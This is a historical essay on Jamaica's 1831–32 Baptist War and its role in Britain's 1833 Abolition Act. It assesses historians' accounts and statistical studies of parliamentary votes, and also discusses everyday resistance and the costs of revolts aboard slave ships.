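Jamaica had about 300,000 enslaved people and some 30,000 whites. *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (Reckord, 1968) traces the excitement there to April 1831, when abolitionists in the Commons began to demand immediate abolition instead of gradual reform. The Colonial Office expected this to cause trouble. In June it sent the Caribbean governors a royal proclamation to use if they saw signs of unrest, but Jamaica's governor, Lord Belmore, did not publish it until December.

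The planters did much to spread the news themselves. Between July and November they held protest meetings across the island, where speakers called for armed revolt against Britain and talked of getting help from the United States. Newspapers printed the speeches. Few enslaved people could follow events in London closely, but they passed the gist around in stories. In one, a magistrate had told his fellow whites that the king was going to free black people. In another, the Jamaican Assembly meant to keep the women and children and shoot the men like pigeons. In July the Baptist missionary William Knibb wrote that the slaves were waiting for King William to send "their free paper". A six-month drought followed by heavy rain had also damaged enslaved people's food crops, and smallpox and dysentery were spreading.

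Samuel Sharpe, a domestic slave in Montego Bay, could read and closely followed the campaign in England. He was a leader in the town's Baptist church and had a following among the "native" Baptists, who mixed Christianity with African forms of worship and met without a missionary. Religious meetings were the only organised gatherings that owners permitted, so a conspiracy could grow there. After prayers, Sharpe or one of his aides would ask a chosen few to stay behind and swear on the Bible not to work after Christmas. His favourite text was "No man can serve two masters". Some followers said he told them that Parliament had already passed the law freeing them, though Reckord thinks he was too well informed to believe it. Between August and December the plan spread across some 600 square miles of western Jamaica.

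Sharpe described the plan in jail to a Methodist missionary, Henry Bleby. The slaves were to sit down and refuse to work after the Christmas holiday, when the cane harvest began and a stoppage would hurt the planters most. They would return to work only when their owners acknowledged that they were free and agreed to pay wages. Sharpe expected the whites to shoot some of the strikers as an example, and the others were to keep refusing without fighting back.

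Two other leaders, Robert Gardner and Thomas Dove, took military titles and led an armed force. They said instead that Sharpe had planned an armed revolt and had chosen Christmas because the whites would be away in the towns, leaving their guns on the estates. All three men were prisoners when they gave their accounts, so Sharpe had reason to play down the violence and his lieutenants had reason to blame him for it. Reckord suggests that most people were to strike while a smaller armed group backed them. That would explain both accounts, and why the oath was only an oath not to work.

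### Fire and suppression

The whites had some warning. A week before Christmas, a labour dispute on Salt Spring estate, near Montego Bay, led magistrates to call for troops, and on 22 December Belmore sent warships. The next day slaves on two estates in Trelawny parish stopped work. The missionaries learned of the plan only when they met their congregations for the Christmas services, and tried to stop it. On 27 December Knibb told a crowd at the opening of a chapel that the story of the king's gift was false and begged them to go back to work. His listeners were furious and accused the ministers of deserting them.

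That evening someone set fire to the trash house on Kensington estate, which held dried cane waste that planters burned as fuel. The estate stood on a hill, and its fire served as a signal. The plan Sharpe described did not include burning property, and the fire may have been an accident. But a neighbour had warned the owner that morning that slaves meant to burn the estate, and people said the rebels had numbered the estates in the order they would burn them.

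The rebels' main armed force, the Black Regiment, had about 150 men and fifty guns. On 28 December the regiment defeated a militia unit and drove it back to Montego Bay, which left the rebels in control of the countryside between three coastal towns. The regiment then marched into the hills, recruiting and setting fires. Elsewhere, enslaved people went on strike without fighting or, on some estates, kept working as usual.

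Most of the rebels took part by burning buildings. In *Fire in Jamaica, 1831–32*, Ogborn (2024) uses planters' compensation claims and trial records to work out what burned. Rebels and troops together burned 207 properties in about four weeks. In St James, the worst-hit parish, 98 of 103 damaged properties lost the house where the owner or overseer lived, and more than forty lost their sugar works. The rebels chose to spare some buildings. A witness reported that three men at Unity Hall agreed to leave the mill and boiling house because these would be useful "if the Country came good". The houses of the enslaved burned on about four-fifths of the estates that lost their sugar works, and Ogborn thinks militiamen or soldiers set most of those fires in revenge. The Jamaican Assembly put total losses at £1,111,628.

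The rebels could beat the local militia but not regular troops. Organised fighting ended in the first days of January 1832, and soldiers hunted fugitives for weeks afterwards. Courts then tried 627 people and executed more than half of them. *Slave rebellions in the Caribbean hasten the end of slavery* (Gott, 2020) reports that the authorities hanged 94 people in Montego Bay alone in the weeks before 4 February. They hanged Sharpe there on 23 May.

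Nobody counted the rebels, and estimates vary widely. Gott gives more than 20,000. Understanding Slavery Initiative's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* gives 60,000, spread over 750 square miles, and The Gazette's *This month in history* gives 60,000 as an upper limit. Ogborn writes only of tens of thousands, but his figures allow a rough check. The 103 damaged properties in St James held an average of 121 enslaved people each, or about 12,500 in total. If burned properties elsewhere were the same size, about 25,000 enslaved people lived on the 207 that burned. Not all of them joined in, but people on some estates that didn't burn went on strike. It is therefore believable that there were 20,000 active rebels, but 60,000 is hard to reach without counting everyone who stopped work, or perhaps everyone living in the districts the rebels held.

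The rebels killed few people. The governor's return listed 14 white dead in the whole revolt. Reckord finds only two violent crimes against whites, which suggests that most of the 14 died in fighting. At Ginger Hill estate the rebels held the overseer under threat of death, then made him sign away his authority.

Counts of the enslaved dead vary. The Gazette reports over 200 killed in the revolt and over 300 executed, Gott gives more than 300 for each, and the Understanding Slavery Initiative puts the total at around 900 by the end of January. Official totals probably leave out people whom militiamen shot without trial. Bleby guessed there were as many as 2,000 such killings, a figure Scanlan cites in *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation*. But Bleby was speaking to an anti-slavery meeting in Massachusetts in 1858, a generation after the revolt.

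### From Montego Bay to Westminster

The Colonial Office had begun to give up on amelioration before the revolt. *The Colonial Office and the Abolition of Slavery* (1971) describes how officials tried for eight years to win the planters' cooperation and failed. They investigated case after case of Jamaican magistrates protecting cruel owners or punishing slaves for their religion, including the trial of Sam Swiney, which Knibb had publicised in 1830. By 1831 officials were urging emancipation. James Stephen, the office's legal adviser, wrote a memorandum on the subject in October, two months before the fire at Kensington.

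News of the revolt reached London in February 1832. MPs complained that the Jamaican courts martial had ignored proper procedure, and the government demanded copies of the trial records, which are now the main evidence about the revolt. Later news of how the missionaries had been treated was worse for the planters. White Jamaicans blamed the revolt on the missionaries, whose sermons had opposed it. They wrecked chapels and stopped the preaching, and the authorities arrested several missionaries before dropping the charges. The Baptists and Methodists decided that their work could continue only if slavery ended, and sent Knibb and two Methodists, Peter Duncan and John Barry, to explain this in Britain.

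In May both Houses of Parliament set up committees on slavery, which sat until August. The Commons committee was to consider how to end slavery throughout the British dominions, so the debate had already moved some way from whether to abolish it to how. Knibb, Duncan and Barry testified that the slaves were fit for freedom and warned that delay would bring another revolt.

The Reform Act became law in June. It took seats from small boroughs, some of which had sent planters and their friends to the Commons, and gave seats to industrial towns. Many of these towns had large congregations of Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who were the core of the anti-slavery public. Britain's crisis over reform began before the Jamaican revolt, which played no part in the Act's passage.

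Through the second half of 1832, Knibb toured the country calling for immediate abolition. He arrived at a good time for the Agency Committee, which abolitionists had formed in 1831 because they found their older leaders too cautious. It paid lecturers and published lists of acceptable and unacceptable parliamentary candidates. After the general election in December, the first under the new rules, only about thirty MPs had money in the sugar colonies. Many of the winners had pledged to support abolition.

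Ministers still moved slowly. Colonial Office papers on emancipation went to the cabinet in early December. In January 1833 the cabinet considered a plan by Lord Howick, the junior minister at the Colonial Office and the prime minister's son, to abolish slavery completely from 1 January 1835. The government left slavery out of the King's Speech in February, which set out its programme. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who now led the abolitionists in the Commons, threatened to introduce his own motion, and in March he pressed ministers to commit to a date. The cabinet abandoned Howick's plan, Howick left the Colonial Office, and Edward Stanley became colonial secretary. Petitions arrived all spring, mostly from Dissenting congregations and the towns, with about 1.3 million signatures by the end of the session. About 500 petitions arrived on 14 May, the day Stanley presented the government's plan.

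### Stanley's speech of 14 May 1833

Stanley spoke for about 37 columns of Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. He never mentioned the revolt in Jamaica.

He put public opinion first, telling the Commons that the people of Britain had expressed their determination to end slavery in "a voice so potential, that no Minister can venture to disregard it". He denied that this determination was a passing mood and traced it to the campaign against the slave trade. He argued that Parliament could no longer discuss whether slavery should continue, only the safest and quickest way to end it.

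Stanley gave far more time to the colonial assemblies, which took up roughly a third of the speech. Britain could impose reforms on the colonies it governed directly, such as Trinidad, but Jamaica and the older islands had elected assemblies, which owners controlled. Stanley recounted ten years of their refusals. In 1823 Parliament had asked them to improve the slaves' condition. In 1826 the government had sent them eight model bills, and no colony had adopted any of the bills. He complained that no colony had stopped the flogging of women. A Jamaican owner had testified that he could order 39 lashes for a slave who looked him in the face. Stanley concluded that nothing would happen unless Parliament itself acted.

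Most of the rest dealt with the falling slave population on sugar estates, the slaves' fitness for freedom and the plan itself. Revolt appeared only as an unnamed danger. Stanley warned that reports of the Commons' debates would reach the slaves whatever anyone did, so Parliament could neither go back nor stand still, and that persevering with slavery was "replete with danger". He mentioned the war in Saint-Domingue only when explaining why free people there exported so little sugar.

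Stanley's silence about Jamaica is weak evidence that ministers had forgotten it. They may not have wanted to appear to give way to force, although custom did not forbid the subject, and Lord Grenville had openly used the fear of revolt in 1807. More likely, Stanley avoided mentioning the revolt because it made his own plan look dangerous. He proposed that enslaved people should become "apprenticed labourers", who would give three-quarters of their working time to their former owners for up to twelve years in return for food, clothing and lodging. Reminding MPs that these same people had just burned two hundred properties to get wages would not have helped his case.

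That evening Howick reminded the Commons of "the recent insurrection in Jamaica". He said its leaders had mostly been skilled and trusted slaves whose owners had never flogged them. One had testified that his skin was as smooth as any white man's. Howick said they resented working without pay, and that twelve more years of it would be "almost a certain signal for revolt". He argued that slavery survived from hour to hour only because British soldiers upheld it. On an estate in Antigua a few months earlier, the whole workforce had refused to work, and the manager had needed two companies of infantry to restore order. Howick asked whether MPs who had cheered the Poles for rising against Russia would vote money to kill slaves for doing the same.

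This is the best evidence in the debate that the revolt frightened a well-informed politician, but Howick used it to argue for abolishing slavery at once, without apprenticeship. He said he had come to support abolition itself because every attempt to reform slavery had failed, above all in the past two years. Elsewhere, according to *The Colonial Office and the Abolition of Slavery*, he attributed his final conversion to Knibb's evidence before the Commons committee. The two explanations are compatible, since Knibb testified about how Jamaican slavery worked in practice. The revolt therefore seems to have persuaded Howick partly by bringing a convincing witness to London.

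Parliament changed the plan over the summer. The planters objected to Stanley's offer of a £15 million loan, and the government turned it into a £20 million grant. Abolitionists attacked the apprenticeship and came within a few votes of defeating the government in July, after which Stanley shortened it. The Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833 and took effect on 1 August 1834. It freed enslaved children under six and made all other enslaved people apprentices, for up to six years if they were field workers and up to four if they were not. Apprenticeship ended early, in 1838, under further pressure from abolitionists.

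### Whether the revolt caused the vote

Ward (2022), in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817–32*, calls the revolt "the immediate cause" of the vote, and his summary for the Economic History Society adds that Parliament acted to prevent renewed disorder. But his research is about why the revolt broke out. Deaths exceeded births by a growing margin after 1817, and some historians had taken this as evidence that slavery in Jamaica was getting harsher and that this drove people to revolt. Ward separates the people born in Africa from those born in Jamaica and finds that the gap grew mainly because the Africans were ageing and planters could no longer buy more people to replace them. By the late 1820s, Jamaican-born people were having enough children to maintain their numbers, and more of those children were surviving. Rates of running away held steady and were usually below average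 on the estates that later rebelled.

If conditions were not getting worse, something else must explain why the revolt came when it did. Ward attributes the timing to the British campaign of 1830–31, which led enslaved people to think that freedom was theirs to take, and to loose supervision, which let Baptist congregations organise. Reckord's account supports this explanation. So does the Colonial Office's proclamation, sent out in June 1831, which shows that officials foresaw the danger from the campaign six months before the revolt.

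If British abolitionism produced both the revolt and the Act, the revolt might have been a side effect of a campaign that was going to win anyway, and so might deserve little credit for the Act.

But a revolt that the campaign provoked could still have helped the campaign succeed. News of the Commons debates reached every British colony in 1831, and no other colony had a revolt on the scale of Jamaica's. The campaign gave people hope, and the planters' meetings made the rumours more believable, but Sharpe and his aides made a plan and got thousands of people to swear to it. The aftermath also had effects that campaigners in Britain could not have produced alone. Without the revolt, white Jamaicans would have had no reason to wreck the chapels when they did, and Knibb would probably have spent 1832 in Falmouth, Jamaica.

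Historians who accept that the revolt contributed to abolition disagree about how. Reckord thinks it contributed indirectly, mainly through the missionaries, and by showing some officials that keeping slavery could be more dangerous and expensive than ending it. She adds that the effect of the threat on the government and the public had "yet to be established". Gott holds that the revolts forced a reluctant government to act. Ogborn argues that the rebels' determination and the planters' revenge showed that slavery could continue only with increasing violence, often against fellow Christians. Scanlan thinks the attacks on white missionaries were decisive and "forced Parliament's hand".

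The evidence for sympathy is stronger than the evidence for fear. Haigh traces the missionaries' story through newspapers, religious magazines and public meetings, and concludes that it was a major factor in rousing evangelical voters. These voters signed the petitions and extracted pledges from candidates, and Stanley said no minister could ignore public pressure. The evidence for fear comes largely from Howick and from witnesses who were trying to persuade Parliament. Attacks on a few white ministers may have moved the British public more than the hanging of over 300 black rebels. The public had responded in the same way to the earlier Demerara revolt, with Smith as the martyr.

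Fear of further revolts could also have made slave owners more willing to accept abolition. Leon Ablan (2024) finds that after a large revolt, Jamaica's slave prices and exports fell, while its debt and its spending on soldiers and police rose. Owners who expected more such losses had reason to take compensation while Parliament was offering it.

The Demerara revolt also shows how little a revolt could achieve by itself. Like Jamaica's, it involved thousands of rebels, savage repression and a persecuted missionary, yet Parliament left slavery in place. The Jamaican revolt helped a movement that was already strong. By 1832 abolitionists were demanding immediate freedom and paying lecturers to make the case to a new electorate, and the Colonial Office had lost patience with the assemblies.

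Without the revolt, Parliament would very probably still have abolished slavery in the 1830s. The Reform Act, the Agency Committee, the pledges and Stephen's memorandum did not depend on it, and the assemblies would have gone on refusing to cooperate. It is much less certain that the Act would have passed in 1833. Even after the revolt, the inquiries and a landslide election, ministers left slavery out of the King's Speech and announced a plan only under pressure from Buxton and the petitioners. With a weaker campaign behind him, Buxton might have had to settle for freeing only children born after a certain date, as he had proposed in 1823. The planters did not expect emancipation so soon. Ward sees a sign of this in their efforts to keep alive infants who would not do profitable work for years.

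The revolt therefore probably brought abolition forward by a few years, though nobody can measure the difference. A delay might have grown longer than anyone intended, because the king dismissed the Whig government in November 1834 and the election that followed cut the Whigs' large majority in the Commons.

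## A statistical test of whether revolts moved votes in Parliament

Howick's speech shows how one politician reacted to the Jamaican revolt, but the Commons had 658 members, and most of them never explained their votes. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) tests whether revolts affected how members voted. The paper is an unfinished draft, dated October 2024, by a political economist at King's College London.

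Leon-Ablan's argument starts with absentee owners, many of whom treated enslaved people as an investment. The damage from a revolt, and the cost of guarding against another, made enslaved people in that colony less valuable as property. By the 1820s few people in Britain wanted to buy Caribbean property, and the law had made it very hard to sell enslaved people from one colony to another. An owner in that position might be glad to give up enslaved people for government money, and might press the local MP to vote for abolition with compensation. On this account, revolts influenced owners through their financial effects, and owners didn't need to fear for their lives or sympathize with the rebels.

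### The design and the main result

Some English towns had many residents who owned people in Jamaica, while slave owners in other towns owned people in quieter colonies such as Barbados. If Leon-Ablan is right, MPs for the towns with ties to Jamaica should have been more supportive of abolition. He can test this because slave owners later had to claim compensation, and University College London has put the records of those claims online.

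His sample is the 192 borough constituencies of England and Wales, which were towns with their own MPs. For each borough, he counts the residents who owned at least one enslaved person in a colony that had a large revolt (at least 1,000 participants) between 1823 and 1832.

Support for abolition is harder to measure because the Act passed its second reading unopposed, so there is no list of MPs for and against it. Leon-Ablan instead uses seven divisions, or recorded votes, from June and July 1833 on the details of the plan. The abolitionists lost all seven, and the surviving lists name only the losing side, so an MP who stayed away counts the same as one who voted against them. He counts a town as supporting abolition if any of its MPs sided with the abolitionists at least once. By that measure, 89 of the 192 towns supported it.

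He then compares towns that were similar in other respects, such as their county, how many antislavery petitions they had sent and whether their MP owned slaves. The main coefficient is 0.137. He measures exposure to revolts on a logarithmic scale, so this means that doubling the number of exposed owners in a town went with a rise of about nine percentage points in the chance that the town supported abolition. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to 18 points.

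To turn this into votes, Leon-Ablan multiplies the coefficient by the average town's exposure and then by 192, which gives 42.5. Using the median town's exposure gives 37, hence his estimate of 37 to 43 votes. That would be nearly half of all the support he finds, but because of the same imprecision, the larger figure could be as low as 5 or as high as 80. A town counts if its MP took the abolitionist side at least once in seven chances, so these are not 40 or so votes in any one division.

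Two further results support his case. He compares the votes of 1833 with an 1826 vote on a motion criticising the Jamaican authorities for executing eight slaves after unfair trials. Exposed towns were somewhat more likely to have moved towards the abolitionist side between the two votes. They were no more likely than other towns to have had a candidate in the 1832 election who pledged to support abolition, which suggests that they weren't unusually abolitionist to begin with.

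### Prices and the comparison between colonies

The first step in the argument is that revolts made enslaved people less valuable, and the evidence for it is thin. Leon-Ablan collected Jamaican slave prices from the forced sales of bankrupt estates, but the series ends in 1827, four years before the Baptist War. Prices dropped suddenly after the Argyle War, a smaller episode of secret meetings and unrest in Jamaica in December 1823 and January 1824, and then kept falling. But they might have fallen without any revolt, because Britain had adopted amelioration in 1823 and from 1825 enforced a near-total ban on selling enslaved people between colonies, which kept Jamaican owners from selling to newer colonies where planters paid more.

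The evidence on the Baptist War itself is only indirect. The jump in Jamaica's military spending was brief, partly because Britain took over the cost, and the island's debt had been rising since well before the revolt.

Leon-Ablan replies that the prospect of reform would have lowered prices in every colony, but only owners in colonies with revolts changed their politics. To show this, he repeats the analysis for the five colonies with the most enslaved people, one at a time.

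| Colony where residents owned people | Large revolt, 1823–32 | Coefficient | Plausible range (95 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Yes | 0.149 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| British Guiana (Demerara) | Yes | 0.186 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
| Barbados | No | 0.055 | −0.09 to 0.20 |
| Antigua | No | 0.077 | −0.09 to 0.24 |
| St Vincent | No | 0.173 | −0.04 to 0.38 |

He points out that only the first two ranges exclude zero, but the ranges overlap almost entirely, so this doesn't show that the first two colonies differ from the other three. St Vincent had no large revolt, yet its coefficient is bigger than Jamaica's. Fewer people owned slaves there, so the estimate is less precise and may be high by chance, but it still gives little reason to conclude that owners in colonies without revolts behaved differently. Antigua may not belong among the peaceful colonies, since the draft's own appendix lists unrest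 and arson there in 1831 among revolts involving thousands.

The size and prosperity of towns could explain all five rows more simply. Large, prosperous towns had more residents of every kind, including slave owners, and may have elected more abolitionist MPs for reasons unrelated to the revolts. In another of Leon-Ablan's estimates, the total number of slave owners in a town, wherever their property was, predicts support for abolition almost as strongly (0.122) as the number exposed to revolts. His main analysis adjusts for that total, but it uses a plain count for the total and a logarithm for exposure. It also leaves out population, so exposure could still be a proxy for town size.

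His best answer to doubts about differences between colonies is a comparison within Jamaica. The Baptist War affected mainly four western parishes. In the 157 towns that had any Jamaican owners, he counts only those who owned people in these parishes and finds a coefficient of 0.18. Differences between Jamaica and Barbados cannot explain this result, though town size might.

Leon-Ablan also uses an instrumental variable, a third factor that makes revolts more likely but has no other connection with the votes, so that any link between it and the votes should run through the revolts. He chose rugged land, which gives rebels cover and somewhere to escape to. For each town, he calculates how rugged the colonies were where its residents owned people, uses that to predict the town's exposure to revolts, and checks whether predicted exposure is associated with support for abolition. It is, with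 a coefficient of 0.143, almost the same as before.

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because his measure of ruggedness follows exposure extremely closely, probably because Jamaica was hilly and by far the largest colony. The F-statistic, the usual test of an instrument's strength, should be at least 10, and his is 624. If the instrument is nearly a copy of the original measure, it probably has the same flaws. Ruggedness also poorly matches where revolts happened. Demerara had a large revolt although its plantations lay on a flat coast, while mountainous Dominica had none in these years.

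### What an owner would have wanted in the seven divisions

The study's most serious problem is what the seven divisions were about. Three concerned apprenticeship and four concerned compensation.

| Date in 1833 | What the abolitionist side wanted | What it would have cost owners |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June | Wages for apprentices | Unpaid labour |
| 11 June | £15 million in compensation, not £20 million | £5 million |
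| 11 June | No grant of £20 million | The whole grant |
| 24 July | A shorter apprenticeship | Years of unpaid labour |
| 25 July | No apprenticeship clause | All the unpaid labour |
| 31 July | No fixed sum of £20 million in the Bill | A guaranteed amount |
| 31 July | Half the money held back until apprenticeship ended | Prompt payment of £10 million |

In every case the abolitionist side offered owners less than the government did. So an owner who had given up on Jamaica and wanted compensation should have asked his MP to vote with the government. Leon-Ablan partly acknowledges this in his appendix, where he describes a vote for the £20 million as "in support of slave owners".

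In the debate of 31 July, recorded in Hansard, the owners' representatives opposed holding back half the compensation. Stanley also objected because, at 8 per cent interest, a six-year delay would reduce the value of £10 million to £6 or £7 million. Patrick Stewart, who spoke for the West India interest, begged the House to keep its bargain and said he would rather abandon the plan than accept the delay. He had also refused a shorter apprenticeship, and said he would have refused it even for a grant of £50 million. His position is good evidence that some owners had come to want abolition with compensation. But MPs who agreed with him would have been in the majority, whose names are not in the lists.

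The lists also group together members with very different aims. Lord Norreys opposed the £20 million but told the House that he did not support the rest of the Bill either. William Cobbett, the radical member for Oldham, refused to vote "one farthing" because hungry English labourers would pay the tax, and he doubted that freed people would do much work without compulsion. A "Chlandos, Lord" in the same minority is apparently the Marquess of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby. Leon-Ablan cites Chandos's sudden conversion to abolition in early 1833 as a sign that owners were changing sides, but in this vote he seems to have opposed paying them. Norreys and Chandos fall outside the sample because they sat for counties, but Cobbett sat for a borough, and his vote counts as support for abolition.

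Leon-Ablan's theory might still hold for the apprenticeship votes. An owner who expected another revolt might have seen little value in years of unpaid labour, especially if he thought, like Howick, that apprenticeship would provoke one. He could want both the full £20 million and a short apprenticeship. Separate results for the two kinds of division would help test this, but the draft reports only combined results for all seven divisions. It also states incorrectly that the House rejected the apprenticeship clause on 25 July, when the House passed it.

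Leon-Ablan (2026), in *Geopolitics and institutional change*, argues that owners supported reform out of self-interest in 1807, when MPs with Caribbean ties moved in large numbers towards abolishing the slave trade. Britain had conquered new colonies with plenty of empty land for sugar, and planters in the older colonies wanted to keep enslaved workers from being sent there. He estimates that sugar prices and plantation profits would have been substantially lower if the trade had continued. Voting with the abolitionists in the seven divisions of 1833 offered owners no comparable gain.

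If revolts did win the abolitionists some forty votes, those votes could have mattered on 24 July, though they did not decide whether the Act passed. The abolitionists lost that day's vote by only 158 to 151, which The Spectator called a "virtual defeat" for the government, and the narrow result led Stanley to shorten the apprenticeship. If exposure to revolts accounted for even a couple of dozen of the 151 votes, it helped to spare field workers several years of unpaid labour.

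### Industry, values and the same votes

In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) attribute British antislavery to changes within Britain. They argue that the Industrial Revolution enriched manufacturers, who had little money in slavery and held liberal views, and that their support made it easier for other middle-class people to join the campaign.

The researchers assigned 12,124 antislavery petitions from 1788 to 1833 to about 9,000 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for the period, so they used two substitutes. One combines the share of a parish lying over coal with the growth of national coal consumption. The other combines the number of water mills a parish had in the fifteenth century with the growth of industrial output. They compared each parish with itself over time. Petitions grew about 19 per cent more in the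 parishes with the most coal than in those with none, and 21 per cent more in parishes with ten old water mills than in those without any. Allowing for differences in terrain and location reduces the coal estimate by about a third and the mill estimate by a fifth, but both remain clear.

Other evidence connects manufacturers to the campaign. Of the 281 signers of an 1806 Manchester petition whose occupations are known, 43 were manufacturers, the largest group, and they tended to sign early. In Parliament, industrialist MPs were more likely than others to take the antislavery side in 1833. Economic interest doesn't explain everything. Only 7 per cent of MPs with noble titles had links to slave ownership, against 30 per cent of merchant MPs, yet the nobles were no keener on abolition. Figueroa and Fouka attribute this to values. Industrialists used more words about fairness and harm than other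 MPs in speeches on all subjects, and the nobles used fewer.

The two studies are compatible on the main question. Industry could explain why antislavery grew over fifty years, and revolts could still explain why some towns' MPs took the abolitionist side in 1833. But their findings about slave owners conflict. Using nearly the same votes, Figueroa and Fouka find that MPs who owned slaves were significantly more likely to oppose abolition. This is to be expected if the abolitionist side of those votes was bad for owners, and harder to explain if owners pressed their MPs to take that side. Perhaps only owners hit by revolts changed their minds, but Figueroa and Fouka don't separate slave-owning MPs by colony, so their results can't show whether this happened.

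The studies also suggest different sources for the petitions. Leon-Ablan finds that exposed towns sent more antislavery petitions after a revolt. He suspects that slave owners were behind them, since ordinary campaigners would rarely have known which colonies their neighbours owned people in. This is hard to believe, because the petitions came mostly from Dissenting congregations and, as Figueroa and Fouka show, increasingly from industrial places.

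Neither study would detect an effect that reached the whole country at once, for example if news of a revolt turned voters against slavery in Bath and Leeds alike. Figueroa and Fouka adjust for anything that raised petitioning everywhere in a given year, which would include such news. Leon-Ablan compares exposed towns with others, but people in all of them could read about the Baptist War in the newspapers, and many heard Knibb or another missionary speak.

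## Slow work, sabotage, legal complaint and revolt aboard ship

Everyday resistance cost owners money every year in lost output and overseers' wages. Revolts on slave ships imposed similar costs on merchants. Either could in principle have weakened slavery without a plantation uprising.

### Effort, care and the cost of supervision

How much damage a resentful worker could do to his owner's interests depended on the job. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Fenoaltea (1984) distinguishes work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. Digging ore is unpleasant but simple work that needs effort. An overseer can see whether a man is doing it, and the threat of pain will make him do more. Careful work depends on attention and judgement, which an overseer can't easily see. A worker who fears and resents his owner is likely to do it badly,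 and he can ruin it on purpose with little risk of getting caught. Ordinary rewards therefore serve an owner better than pain for this kind of work.

A sugar estate needed both work that was easy to supervise and work that depended on the worker's judgement. A driver could see at once if a man cutting cane had fallen behind, and could whip him. The man who boiled the juice had to judge when the syrup was ready to crystallise. If he let it burn, the owner lost the product of days of field work and could seldom prove that he had done it on purpose.

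Owners preferred to use slaves where supervision was easy. *Serfdom versus slavery* (2015), a blog essay that draws on Fenoaltea, gives mining, cotton picking and above all the sugar harvest as examples. Planters also reorganised work to make it easier to watch. According to the National Humanities Center, they divided cultivation into simple tasks, which gangs of field hands did in step under an overseer or driver with a whip.

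Skilled work was harder to divide up like this, and an owner might do better by paying for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of an enslaved carpenter's work is worth £50 if he takes care and £30 if he doesn't, and that watching and punishing him costs £10. The owner makes £20 by using force, but £35 by letting the carpenter keep £15 in return for careful work. If the carpenter saved £10 a year, he could buy his freedom for £100 after ten years. The owner would have had ten years of careful work and could use the £100 to buy someone else.

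Owners did make bargains like this. Hanson's *The Future of Slavery* is a short review of the economic literature, which it then applies to emulations. It finds that domestic slaves, slaves in complex jobs and slaves with better chances of sabotage or escape more often had some control over their work and kept part of their earnings. Some eventually bought their freedom. In the cities of the American South, slaves commonly paid their owners a fixed sum plus a share of any further earnings.

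The effect of everyday resistance is hard to measure, because if an owner paid a craftsman to prevent sabotage, his account book would show the payment but not the damage it prevented. Rewards also don't prove that an owner feared sabotage, since he might have used them to get better work. Planters even used them for field work. According to Morgan, some set their gangs a quota and gave them free time once they had met it. In the 1780s the Barbados planter Joshua Steele banned the whip on his estate and paid his enslaved workers. Abolitionists praised the experiment and local planters ridiculed it, so their accounts are poor evidence of whether it made money.

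None of these bargains threatened slavery as a system. The carpenter in the example freed himself, but he also paid for his replacement. *Serfdom versus slavery* suggests that Rome could use slaves for careful work partly because freed slaves could join Roman society. If so, the prospect of freedom gave slaves a reason to work well and helped slavery spread into skilled trades.

### Revolt aboard ship

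Merchants kept better records of costs than most planters did, so historians can say more about what resistance cost the slave trade. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) found that about 8.6 per cent of slave ships returning to Nantes, in France, had met with a revolt or an attack, and estimates that 8 to 10 per cent of all slave voyages did. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* puts the figure at about 2 per cent. The difference probably comes from missing records. Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* reports that Richardson counted 392 shipboard revolts in data on more than 27,000 voyages, or about 1.5 per cent, but many voyages left no account of what happened on board. The higher estimate relies on the fuller records from Nantes.

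Revolts almost never got anyone home. Most ended with the rebels dead or recaptured, and when a ship got back to Africa, local slavers often seized the people on board and sold them again. *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?* points out that crews tortured and killed conspirators, while a successful revolt would benefit every captive. Each captive therefore had a reason to leave the risk to others. A field hand did not have this problem when she worked slowly, because she could do it alone.

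Merchants spent heavily to prevent revolts. *Iberian Dominance and the Intrusion of the Northern Europeans* describes the barricado, a huge timber wall that carpenters built across the middle of British, French and Dutch slave ships. It carried swivel guns, and cannon loaded with small shot pointed through it at the space where the men were chained. These ships typically took 140 days to fill on the West African coast, so the first captives to board might spend seven months aboard before they reached the Americas. About two-thirds of revolts happened in African waters.

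Wilson Quarterly reports that the danger of revolt led merchants to double their crews. It also cites Richardson's estimate that, without revolts, ships would have carried perhaps 600,000 more people in the long eighteenth century and a million more over the whole history of the trade. Ships carried at least 11 million people, so the larger figure means that revolts kept about one person in twelve off the ships.

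The reasoning behind such an estimate is that extra crew and guns raised the cost of a voyage, which raised the price of captives and so reduced the number of people planters bought. Other figures allow a rough check. Smallwood, in *Saltwater Slavery*, quotes a finding that the Atlantic crossing doubled the price of a captive, so it accounted for about half of what a planter paid. AIM Academy's *Slave Resistors in North America and the Caribbean*, an online lesson that cites no source, puts the cost of preventing revolts at about 18 per cent of the cost of the crossing. Security would then make up about 9 per cent of the final price and would have raised that price by a tenth. If planters bought about 1 per cent fewer people for every 1 per cent rise in price, the trade would have shrunk by about 9 per cent, close to Richardson's estimate.

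That agreement makes his estimate plausible, but it depends on an unsourced percentage and a guess about how planters responded to prices. The estimate may also be too high. Merchants took on extra sailors partly because so many died of disease, and they carried guns partly to fight off other Europeans. Richardson also had little data on ships that were not British, French or Dutch. The Portuguese, who ran much of the trade, usually bought their captives from prisons on shore and loaded them all at once. Their ships had smaller crews for the number of people on board, and there is no sign that they built barricados except in one branch of their trade.

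Insurance records also suggest that merchants could bear the cost of revolts. Pearson and Richardson's *Insuring the Transatlantic Slave Trade* studied 399 policies, mostly on ships from Bristol. Insurers usually paid nothing for a revolt unless the loss came to more than a tenth of the value insured. On a £6,000 policy that valued each captive at £30, at least twenty people had to die before insurers paid. An average of 25 captives died per revolt, but a few disasters raise that figure, and in most revolts fewer than half as many died. Merchants therefore bore the cost of most revolts themselves. Premiums for the crossing were three or four times what the risk of shipwreck alone would justify, perhaps in part because captives might resist. Even so, insurance in total came to only about a tenth of the cost of sending out a voyage, and Pearson and Richardson conclude that insuring slavers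 was a "generally unexceptional business".

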